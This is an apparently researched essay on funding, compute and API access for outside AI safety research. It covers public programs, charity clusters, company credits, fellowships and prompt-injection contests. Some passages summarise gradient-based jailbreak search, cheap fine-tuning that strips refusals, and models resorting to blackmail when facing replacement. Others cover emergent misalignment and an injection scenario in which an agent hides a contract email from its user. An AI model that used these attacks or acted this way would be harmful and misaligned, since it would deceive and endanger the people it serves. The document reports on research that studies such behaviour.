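In July 2024, Srikumar and four colleagues released *Beyond Perplexity*, a paper on what happens to language models when engineers shrink them to run on a laptop or phone. They compressed models by pruning (deleting weights) and by quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), then tested them for toxic output, social bias and unequal treatment of dialects. Quantization mostly preserved a model's level of bias, while pruning made models deteriorate quickly. Compression sometimes reduced toxic text but increased other kinds of bias in the same model, so a developer who checked only one measure could be badly misled.

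The paper came out two months after the award, so most of the work must have been under way already. The free computing hours are more likely to have helped follow-up papers than to have made this one possible.

Joey Hejna, a PhD student on the robotics project, told Stanford HAI that it "would not be possible" without the GPU hours, because good vision-language models have at least 7 billion parameters. Although grant recipients tend to say such things in their university's news, Hejna's reason is specific and fits the survey evidence, since training a model of that size is well beyond what most academic labs can do in reasonable time.

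Whatever the project, NAIRR offers no unreleased models, closed weights or internal company records.

### The British approach

The UK's AI Research Resource has fewer machines than NAIRR, but its computing power is much more concentrated. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a CPU. That is four times the number of comparable chips on NAIRR's list. Running all year, Isambard-AI could supply almost 48 million GPU-hours. Dawn, in Cambridge, adds 1,024 Intel GPUs.

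Researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. Its Gateway route handles requests for up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, which is more than enough for the month-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example. Separate calls cover larger requests.

The British government also promised its AI Safety Institute priority access to the new machines when it set up the institute in November 2023 (it became the AI Security Institute in 2025). This access is a potentially large subsidy for independent safety research. Researchers outside the institute benefit only if it works with them or funds them, as it does through its Alignment Project.

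Priority determines a place in the queue, though, and could mean 1 percent of the hours or 30 percent. Comparing the British safety share with the American one would require the number of hours the institute used and the topics of the projects that came in through the open calls.

### Other public programs

Most other governments describe their computing programs as support for industry or science, and mention safety in general terms if at all.

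| Program | Capacity or budget | Status | Stated safety purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips | Sites chosen between December 2024 and October 2025 | "Trustworthy" AI in general; startups and small firms are the main users in view |
| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion | Launched December 2024 | None specific to the computing; the national AI safety institute has its own C$50 million |
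| CalCompute (California) | No machines yet | A September 2025 law requires a plan by January 1, 2027 | AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" |
| Empire AI (New York) | Over $400 million at its launch in 2024 | Operating in Buffalo | Responsible AI in the public interest |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, rented out below cost | Operating | A separate program for safe and trusted AI |

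CalCompute has the most explicit safety language of the programs in the table, but it does not have any computers. The wording is probably there because the law that established CalCompute, California's SB 53, also sets transparency rules for the largest AI developers. Safety researchers could apply to several of the other programs today, but they would compete with startups and climate scientists under rules that give safety no particular weight.

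### Whether general computing speeds up AI itself

If only about a tenth of a program goes to safety, people who worry about AI risk might consider the rest harmful, because academics invent methods that companies then use. FlashAttention, which greatly reduced the time and memory models need to process long texts, came largely from Stanford researchers in 2022. Direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train models on human judgments, came from Stanford the year after. Neither needed a giant cluster. On this view, giving GPUs to hundreds of teams and requiring them to publish provides the AI industry with free research.

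The usual reply is that an extra GPU-hour changes almost nothing for a company like Meta or Microsoft, but can decide whether a graduate student's safety project happens. CSET cited estimates that the two companies had each bought over 150,000 H100s, and Meta was aiming for 350,000 by the end of 2024. The pilot's 5,000 were 1.4 percent of Meta's target. The reply is right about hardware, but it doesn't fully answer the point about FlashAttention, because a good idea spreads even if it took few GPUs to find.

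Nine of the twelve projects in the table apply AI to another field, such as medicine or climate science, and work like permafrost mapping does very little to make chatbots more capable. The other three, on compressed language models, vision models and robots, work on methods that AI developers in general could use. These three are also the strongest candidates to count as safety research. Safety and capabilities are hard to separate in the compression project, where the Utah group tests whether small models are trustworthy and Bates says the work may speed up their adoption.

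So the objection is weak evidence that these programs do net harm, but a stronger reason not to count their whole budget as safety spending. A funder who wanted more safety research from the same machines could reserve hours for it. A tenth of Voltage Park's donation would be 100,000 H100 hours, enough for 17 month-long studies, each on a server with eight H100s.

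## Compute and grants from charities and government safety institutes

In February 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, began giving researchers free time on a cluster reserved for safety research. The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to CAIS's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Running all year, those chips supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.4 million to rent at November 2026 prices. The NAIRR pilot was far bigger, but if a tenth of the 3.3 million hours that CSET counted there went to safety, safety researchers got about 330,000. The comparison is loose because some of the NAIRR hours were on nodes with several GPUs.

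The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted around 200 users of its cluster, 63 projects and 32 papers. In *AISN #45* (2024), the center reported totals of about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024. If the cluster ran constantly in 2024, it used about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper, somewhat more than the Utah group's NAIRR grant. The true figure is lower, since no cluster is always in use and some projects never produce a paper.

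By April 2025, the Center for AI Safety had stopped taking applications for its cluster, which its form described as "primarily for professors." By September, the center was inviting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, according to its *compute cluster* page.

### Three papers from the cluster

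The center's page lists about 50 papers. Andy Zou and colleagues wrote the best known, which automated the search for jailbreaks. Their method adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request and uses an open model's gradients to find changes to the string that should make a compliant answer more likely. It then tries a batch of these changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Strings found on open models also got past the safeguards of closed models such as GPT-4. Ordinary APIs don't provide the gradients the search needs, but anyone could download the open models and compute them. The search also takes many rounds of computing, so the scarce resource was GPU time.

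Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. It may name a piece when asked about its composer, yet fail to name the composer when asked about the piece. Prompting alone can't establish this, because researchers don't know which sentences were in the original training data. Fine-tuning a model on invented facts lets them control what it learns, but a convincing result takes many such runs.

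For a few hundred dollars, Pranav Gade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's open model, until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. The low price is the main finding because it means almost anyone can strip the safeguards from a model with open weights. At that price, the researchers could probably have paid for the final run themselves, though failed attempts and comparisons would have added to the bill.

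Some entries on the list have little to do with outside access. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, is listed as an author on eight entries, and the center describes Zou's paper as its own research. Two other entries, on detecting Android malware and finding vulnerabilities in ordinary source code, are useful security work but not mainly about AI systems.

There is unusually good evidence that one of the in-house papers, HarmBench, has been used. The Center for AI Safety reports that the American and British AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench, a standard set of tests for automated red teaming, when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

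### Looking inside a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) reduces the computing power researchers need by letting many of them share one running copy of a model. Northeastern University in Boston developed it with funding from the National Science Foundation. It runs on Delta, the same Illinois machine on which the Utah group was given computing hours.

On an ordinary research cluster, a user reserves GPUs, loads the model and keeps the GPUs while debugging. With NDIF, the model is already in memory. The researcher writes an experiment in Python using NNsight, an open-source extension of the standard neural network software, PyTorch. For example, the researcher might give the model a sentence, save the activations at the fortieth layer, set one component to zero and record how the answer changes.

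Before running these steps, NNsight collects them into what *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention graph, which describes each operation and where in the model it applies. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the model with those changes and returns the requested values. Researchers can develop a method locally on a small model, then run the same code remotely on a large one. NDIF's *The Fabric* says a task may take only a fraction of a second. People who don't want to write code can use a browser version.

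The savings can be large. Suppose a study of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 50,000 runs of half a second each on two H100s. The runs would take under seven hours and cost about $54 at the November 2026 rental price. Renting the same two chips for a month, mostly to have them available while the researchers think, would cost about $5,600.

NDIF's service is close to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues proposed for closed models. NDIF hosts only open models, but its existence makes it harder to claim that such a service would be technically impractical. A company would still have to restrict what the service returns, because NDIF offers access to a model's parameters, according to the *NNsight and NDIF* project page, and anyone who could request all of them could rebuild the model.

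The free hardware is for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. NDIF has been building its user community with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF lists 32 papers, including some at ICLR and NeurIPS. But it asks people to report work that used either its computers or NNsight, which also runs on a researcher's own GPUs, so some of the 32 may have used only the free software.

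### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute gives out money as well as compute. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13.

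By then the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft had also joined the original backers, who included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The institute called the £27 million "available" in this announcement, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described over £27 million as awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000.

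Alignment Project grants run from £50,000 to £1 million and can pay for salaries, which NAIRR doesn't cover. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promises computing from AWS, and the later page also mentions API credits. Grantees can also discuss their work with an institute researcher. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover its expenses while it waits for the money, but a three-person nonprofit may struggle to.

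The institute highlighted three projects, and their computing needs differ widely:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero is training the checker to have as little agency as possible.
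- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and information to AI. One question is whether making a system forget things on purpose would give people new ways to control its behavior.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Today's methods give little warning of which of many possible solutions a model will settle on.

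The Stanford team needs a lot of compute, because a method that works on toy models may fail on larger ones. The economists can do much of their work with pen and paper, so a program that offered only GPU-hours would have been of little use to them.

The AI Security Institute said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan in March. By August, however, it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

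### Smaller funds

The AI Safety Fund makes grants of similar size on narrower topics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research got a grant to build monitors that detect scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) without access to the model's internals. The California Institute of Technology, another recipient, is using AI to detect proteins that mimic biological threats.

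The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, offers smaller grants through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically $30,000 to $100,000. A $30,000 grant would rent about 15,000 A100 hours. The program also provides office space and local computing in San Francisco and Berlin, and Foresight strongly prefers people who will work there in person. The call that closed on October 31, 2026 also covered nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation, so only part of the money will go to safety. Some of the money is for hardware that individuals or communities own outright, so no donor can later cut off their access to it.

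Schmidt Sciences supports several of these programs. It helps fund the Alignment Project, and it supported SafeBench, a Center for AI Safety competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Researchers also get access to the center's cluster through Schmidt Sciences grants. A researcher whom Schmidt Sciences turns down may therefore have fewer alternatives than there appear to be.

### How many papers a program adds

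Some of the 109 papers credited to the Center for AI Safety's cluster would have been written without it. The center's best evidence of the cluster's effect is a survey of the labs that used it. Seventy percent of the labs that answered said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it significantly sped up their work. The center didn't report how many labs answered, and they may have answered favorably because it had given them free GPUs. A project that was not possible "in its current scope" might have been abandoned without the cluster, or it might have gone ahead with a smaller model.

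A good lab that can win one subsidy has a fair chance of winning another. Joey Hejna, who credited NAIRR with making his Stanford robotics project possible, is also the first author of a paper on the center's list. The paper came from a different project, so he may well have been right that the robotics work needed NAIRR. David Bau, whose Northeastern lab helped build NDIF, is an author of five papers on the same list.

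Someone else might have made the same findings if a given paper had never appeared. *Decoding Compressed Trust*, one of the center's 2024 papers, examined whether language models remain trustworthy after compression and found that quantization did less harm than pruning. *Beyond Perplexity*, from the Utah group, studied nearly the same question that year and found the same thing. Two independent results are more convincing than one, but the field would still have had the main finding without the cluster.

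Lists of papers can also leave out work the program supported. Some authors forget to acknowledge the program, and other researchers use its support for things that don't become papers, such as software, a failed experiment or a warning to a developer.

Citation counts don't establish how much the research contributed to safety. The center's 109 papers had over 4,000 citations, or about 37 each, but a few famous papers could account for most of them. Researchers cite a new jailbreak whether they are defending against it, improving it or arguing that it is overrated. The center itself has argued, in a paper on "safetywashing", that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a heavily cited benchmark might contribute very little to safety.

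A made-up example shows how much the counterfactual can matter. Suppose a program lists 100 papers and the center's survey is accurate, so that without the program 70 would have been impossible in their current scope and 30 would have come out later. The other numbers in the table are assumptions. A loss of 1 is the whole value of a typical paper.

| Without the program | Papers | Loss per paper | Total loss |
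|---|---|---|---|
| No such paper, but the authors do other safety work worth 60 percent as much | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |
| A smaller study, worth 80 percent as much | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| The same paper some months later | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The total is 19.5. Adding a tenth for papers that used the program without crediting it gives:

gain = 1.1 × (20 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.05) ≈ 21 papers

So the program's 100 papers represent a gain of about 21. The gain rises to 35 if the first group of authors would have left safety research entirely, and to 79 if all 70 papers would not have been written and nothing would have replaced them. It falls to 11 if only five would not have been written and the other 65 would have lost a tenth of their value. The center's survey is compatible with all these figures.

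This choice affects a donor's estimate of the cost per paper. At the 2024 rate of 77 papers, and with GPU time valued at rental prices, the cluster cost up to about $56,000 per listed paper. If it added 21 papers for every 100 listed, the cost was up to about $260,000 per added paper.

### Following the applicants who just missed

Some funders ask applicants whether their research would happen without the grant. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". DSIT (2025), the British technology department, also promised to prioritize such work. This is the right question, but every applicant can see that they must say their research depends on the grant to get funded.

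A much better method is to compare applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. Near the cutoff, one strict reviewer can decide the outcome, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. An evaluator would wait perhaps three years, then compare all the safety research each group had produced, regardless of who funded it. If the rejected teams did nearly as much, the grants added little.

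The 41 finalists that the Alignment Project turned down would make a good comparison group, though not a perfect one. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff, and the rules gave finalists four weeks of help from an institute researcher before the decision. With only 20 teams on each side, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could be 31 percentage points, so one round could reveal only a huge effect. Pooling several rounds would help, so the missing 2026 round also makes it harder to tell whether the program works.

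The Center for AI Safety's reviews for 2023 and 2024 describe its users and their papers but not what happened to the applicants it turned away. The Alignment Project will learn more about its grantees from the final reports it requires. It could also learn about the 41 rejected finalists, at almost no cost, by asking them in 2028 for a list of their publications.

### Drawing researchers away from developers

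A safety program can also do harm if it takes people from places where they were more useful. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raise this problem about their own proposal for an international AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would have a lot of computing power, many engineers and access to companies' models by agreement.

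Ho and colleagues worry that safety research may work best close to the people building the systems. Staff inside a company see how it trains its models and can learn about problems that are never published. If they leave, the company also has fewer people who can object to a bad decision. Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the project. They add that the problem may shrink if safety becomes an established practice, separate from research and development.

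Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI, companies that could lose staff. Those affiliations are a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it. It has some support from hiring at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether this was a loss depends on what they would have done had they stayed. A safety researcher whose managers ignored their findings may well accomplish more in government.

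The argument is weaker against grants and free compute. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford can take the Alignment Project's money without leaving their jobs, and economists who start working on AI control add to the supply of safety researchers. Ho and colleagues also expected their project to attract newcomers. Free GPUs might keep some academics from moving to companies for access to hardware.

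Dual appointments have a drawback that Ho and colleagues don't discuss. A researcher who spends half the week at OpenAI isn't independent when testing OpenAI's models. An advisory role compromises the outside project's independence less, but an adviser who visits once a month won't contribute much of the inside knowledge that made the researcher valuable to it.

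## Company schemes for credits, compute and fellowships

AI companies support outside safety research by giving away their own products, usually as API credits, or by paying people to do the research for a few months. Credit awards can be very small. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on AI risks, responsible deployment and AI's effects on society. Recipients can use the credits on any publicly available OpenAI model for 12 months and cannot extend or renew them. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and delivers credits four to six weeks after the review, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*, so an applicant who just misses a review could wait more than four months.

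Anthropic has a similar program, the External Researcher Access Program, which also provides free API credits, though in 2024 these did not cover fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab made a much larger offer in August 2026. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models using Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. A researcher picks an open model and writes the training program on an ordinary computer. The company runs the training on its GPUs and charges by the token. Tinker trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researcher can download, without changing the model's original weights.

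Fellowships provide a stipend as well as compute. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a pilot, runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in compute. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers the same amounts in the United States, and according to Anthropic, its fellows work full-time for four months.

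| Scheme | Amount | Duration | Models | Beyond the public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months | Public OpenAI models | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | 12 months for the credits, up to 6 for support | Open-weight models | Support and scheduled check-ins |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in compute | Almost 5 months | OpenAI models through the API | Mentors, but no access to internal systems |
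| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in compute | 4 months | Mainly open models and public APIs | Mentors |

Staff time is the only thing in the table that an ordinary customer can't buy. It could fill some of the knowledge gaps that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained about. But none of the four schemes promises an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought. A fellow can ask a mentor how a model behaves but may still have to test it through the same API as everyone else.

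Google and Microsoft support outside safety work through pooled funds. Both founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic and OpenAI, and all four companies back its AI Safety Fund. The Forum says the fund had over $10 million in total, including money from charities, and chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals. Microsoft and OpenAI also back the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's contribution would cover thousands of $1,000 credit awards. Cohere's *Catalyst Grants* are for academics, civic institutions and "impact-driven organizations", which could include safety researchers among others.

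### Gifts to science in general

The largest gifts to researchers are not for studying AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program offers free access to 100,000 academics. *OpenAI Will Provide Free AI Models To Select Researchers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it was to start with 10,000 people in the summer of 2026. At the retail price of $200 a month, a year of access for 100,000 people is worth $240 million. OpenAI told Axios that the program was part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027. If the company counts the subscriptions at retail price, they account for nearly all of that commitment.

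Anthropic's AI for Science program provides API credits, particularly for biology. The maximum was $20,000 when the program opened in May 2025, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). That is 20 times the credits OpenAI offers a safety researcher. Thinking Machines Lab also has general research grants starting at $5,000, and its *Tinker* adds $250 per student for university courses.

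Some safety researchers will benefit from these programs, because computer scientists can apply to some of them. But a ChatGPT account is poorly suited to sending 20,000 test prompts, and counting these gifts in a total would greatly exaggerate how much companies give to safety.

### What $1,000, $15,000 and $50,000 buy

At OpenAI's list prices, a $1,000 award pays for the chatbot test from the earlier cost example once on the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra or four times on the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI takes 40 percent off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. With that discount, the award pays for seven tests on Sol but still only one on Astra.

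Experiments with agents use up the money faster. A task in which the model writes 100,000 tokens costs $4 on Astra, not counting input tokens, so the award covers 250 tasks. If the agent does something dangerous in one task out of a thousand, the researcher has a 22 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The award is enough for a pilot study or a student's first paper on a common failure, but not for a serious search for rare failures.

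With $15,000 a month, a fellow can rent about 3,800 H100 hours at Sarı's median price. That is enough to keep five H100s running continuously, compared with a typical academic's four GPUs. The same money would cover 25 of the small interpretability studies in the earlier example, or 20 days on a server with eight H100s. Over four months, the $60,000 total would buy about 31,000 A100 hours, roughly 1.5 times the Utah group's NAIRR award.

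The value of $50,000 on Tinker depends on the size of the model. Suppose one experiment trains a model on 50 million tokens, then tests it with the same number of prompts and answers as the chatbot study. At the rates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, that costs:

- $36 on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the grant covers about 1,390 experiments
- $393 on Inkling, the company's own model with 975 billion parameters, so it covers 127
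- $2,160 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so it covers 23

A team using the small model would have to run almost four experiments a day to spend the grant before it expired. This subsidy matters mainly for the large models, because renting enough GPUs for a model of Inkling's size would cost a university group about $53,000 a month.

### Why a dollar of credits is not a dollar

Credits cost the company less than their face value. A rough formula is:

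cost to the company = face value × share of credits used × (cost of serving ÷ list price)

A $1,000 award of credits costs the company $320 if recipients use 80 percent of their credits and serving a request costs 40 percent of the list price. Both percentages are assumptions, but published discounts make the second plausible. On its September 2026 rate card, Anthropic charges half the standard price for batch processing, in which customers accept a delay. Unless Anthropic loses money on batch requests, serving them costs it at most half the list price.

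Credits cost the company even less when they run on idle chips, since it has already paid for the hardware. But if chips are scarce and a grantee's requests displace a paying customer's, the company loses the full price that customer would have paid, and the credits cost it about their face value.

Tinker also saves money by training only adapters, which lets many customers share one copy of the base model in memory (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). NDIF saves money in much the same way.

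Credits are worth their face value to a researcher only if they replace money the researcher would have spent with the same company within the year anyway. Someone who planned to spend $1,000 on OpenAI's API can use OpenAI credits instead and spend the $1,000 on other things. Someone who wanted to compare Claude with ChatGPT can use those credits only for the ChatGPT side of the comparison.

Huynh's figures allow a more exact estimate for small models. He thinks an A100 with well-optimized software can train an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens an hour. At Sarı's median rental price, that is 14 cents per million tokens, while Tinker charges 44 cents. At these prices, $50,000 of Tinker credits buys as much training as about $16,000 in cash. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs, so he has a reason to make renting look good. His estimate also assumes that the chip is always busy,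 which is rare in research because people stop to fix bugs. He says Tinker is usually cheaper when the chip is in use less than 40 to 50 percent of the time, and that it is better for very large models, which need several machines working together.

Credits also tie a project to one company's decisions. In June 2026 Tinker retired all the models it had launched with, and in July it raised prices by about 10 percent for training and about 50 percent for generating text. Researchers can take their trained adapters elsewhere, but they have to rewrite code that relies on Tinker's own commands.

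The most important limit of credits is that they can't be used to pay people, and staff were by far the largest cost in the earlier assessment example. A professor with salaried students can use $50,000 of credits immediately, but a person with no job needs rent money first, so the fellowships are more useful to newcomers. At $3,850 a week, four months of stipend comes to about $65,000, slightly more than the value of the compute.

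One disadvantage of cash grants is that universities often take a share for overhead. If a university charges overhead at 50 percent of direct costs, a $50,000 grant leaves about $33,000 for research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) rule out paying overhead, so a university has to waive the charge, find the money elsewhere or turn the grant down. If it waives the charge, the whole $50,000 goes to research.

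### What the fellows produced

Anthropic originally planned its program for 10 to 15 fellows working for six months. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 percent of them have published work from their fellowship. If all 200 had received today's terms, the program would have cost about $25 million at face value, including $12 million for compute. That is in the same range as the Alignment Project's £27 million and makes the fellowship one of the larger sources of support for new safety researchers.

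The share of fellows who produced papers used to be higher. It was over 80 percent among earlier fellows, according to the advertisement for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026. The share may have fallen only because recent fellows are still writing theirs. The program has also widened. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five tracks, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. Those two are at least as useful for building stronger models as for making them safe, so a strict count of safety researchers might exclude some of the 200.

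The best of the work is very good. In a project on "subliminal learning", fellows made one model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Misaligned behavior passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. This happened only when both models shared a base model. For developers who train a new model on an older one's output, checking the text for bad content may not be enough.

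Another group placed 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail. The experiment needed only API access, so in principle anyone with a few thousand dollars could have run it, but the researchers needed months to design the scenarios.

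One team published software that lets other researchers build attribution graphs for the open models it supports. These graphs partly reveal the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and researchers can then alter a step and see what changes. Another fellow worked on a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the safeguards on its own models.

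It is harder to say how much of this happened only because of Anthropic's money. Mentors pitch the project ideas and fellows choose among them, so the company already had the ideas and might have given some to its own staff. But research groups usually have more ideas than people to work on them, and many of these would not have been pursued. I can't make a useful guess without knowing what happened to the ideas that no fellow picked, which Anthropic could find out from its old lists.

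The program is also a way to recruit. Over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere. Ho and colleagues worried about movement in the opposite direction, out of companies. Fellows who join Anthropic may do more good there, but they no longer add to the supply of independent researchers.

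OpenAI's fellows are due to finish in February 2027, each with a substantial piece of work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt, a $10 million cash grant program for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individuals, and promised answers within four weeks of the deadline. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

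Even the smallest of those grants was worth 100 times today's maximum credit award, and a lab could use it to hire someone. Newcomers to alignment could also apply. But $10 million would fund only five projects at the top of the range or 100 at the bottom.

The results of grants to university labs are much harder to add up than those of a fellowship. The company knows about fellows' projects from the start, while a university lab combines its grant with money from several other sources. Tracing the effect of the $10 million would mean reading the acknowledgments of every paper from the labs that received it, then working out what each lab would have done without the money.

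OpenAI has since dissolved its superalignment team. According to Particle.news, the company's new Safety Fellowship appeared within hours of a *New Yorker* investigation that reported the dissolution. Jan Leike and Collin Burns, both listed as contributors to the Fast Grants announcement, later appeared among the potential mentors for Anthropic's fellows. They took their experience of supporting outside researchers to a competitor, along with any informal knowledge of which grants had worked.

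### How outsiders found emergent misalignment

One of the most influential findings from outside the big AI companies depended on a product that OpenAI is now withdrawing. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the model praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned.

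Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. So the apparent intent behind the code mattered, as if the model had learned to be the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its user.

Such an experiment is cheap. If each example has 350 tokens, one pass through the data uses 2.1 million tokens, which costs about $53 at the $25 per million that OpenAI still lists for fine-tuning GPT-4.1. Ten repeats on each of three datasets would cost roughly $1,600, plus the cost of testing the models. A credit award could have helped cover this, but a lab without one could probably have found the money.

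The researchers needed permission to fine-tune the model, which OpenAI sold to ordinary customers without requiring a partnership or a research proposal. This probably helped a great deal, since it is hard to imagine anyone predicting in a proposal that training a model on bad code would make it praise the enslavement of humans.

OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to an email from the company that a customer posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The price list includes only two models for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both marked as deprecated. A researcher who wins OpenAI credits today can't repeat the experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra, whether the award is $1,000 or more.

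Researchers can use open models instead. Betley and colleagues also saw emergent misalignment in an open Qwen model, so they might have discovered it without a closed one. Thinking Machines now lists emergent misalignment among the topics it wants to fund, and asks whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause something similar by accident. On Tinker, one pass through 2.1 million tokens with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model costs less than $9. This makes emergent misalignment cheaper to study than it was in 2025, although only OpenAI can now check whether its newest models are prone to it.

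## Competitions that give many testers access to the same systems

On October 20, 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened IPI Black, a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who could hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. In this type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or a forum post. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week through November 2.

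Public contests accept almost anyone who signs up, unlike credits and fellowships, which go to people a company has picked. The organizer connects the models, arranges and usually pays for their use, builds the simulated inboxes and websites, decides what counts as a failure and scores the entries. Some contests give entrants more direct access. In Berkeley RDI's March 2026 contest, *AgentCTF x AgentXploit*, entrants named the model they wanted and the organizers provided it, with $10 of API credit per task.

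### How a round works

Gray Swan ran an earlier contest of the same kind, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, at the end of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant controls the text of one marketing message in the inbox and has to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

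Participants saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take. They wrote their text, read the agent's response and tried again as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to pass two automatic checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored whether the agent's final message kept the user unaware of it.

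The model use would be worth only about $70 per participant, assuming each attempt took 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, each attempt would cost 12 cents, and all 271,588 would cost about $33,000.

Some of the access was not for sale, though. The organizers asked vendors that filtered prompts by default to turn the filters off, and Gray Swan's larger contest earlier in 2025 included several models before their release. Charnock and colleagues classify both kinds of access as AL1. Members of the public therefore briefly had part of what professional evaluators negotiate for, but not the documents, the helpful-only version or the 20 days.

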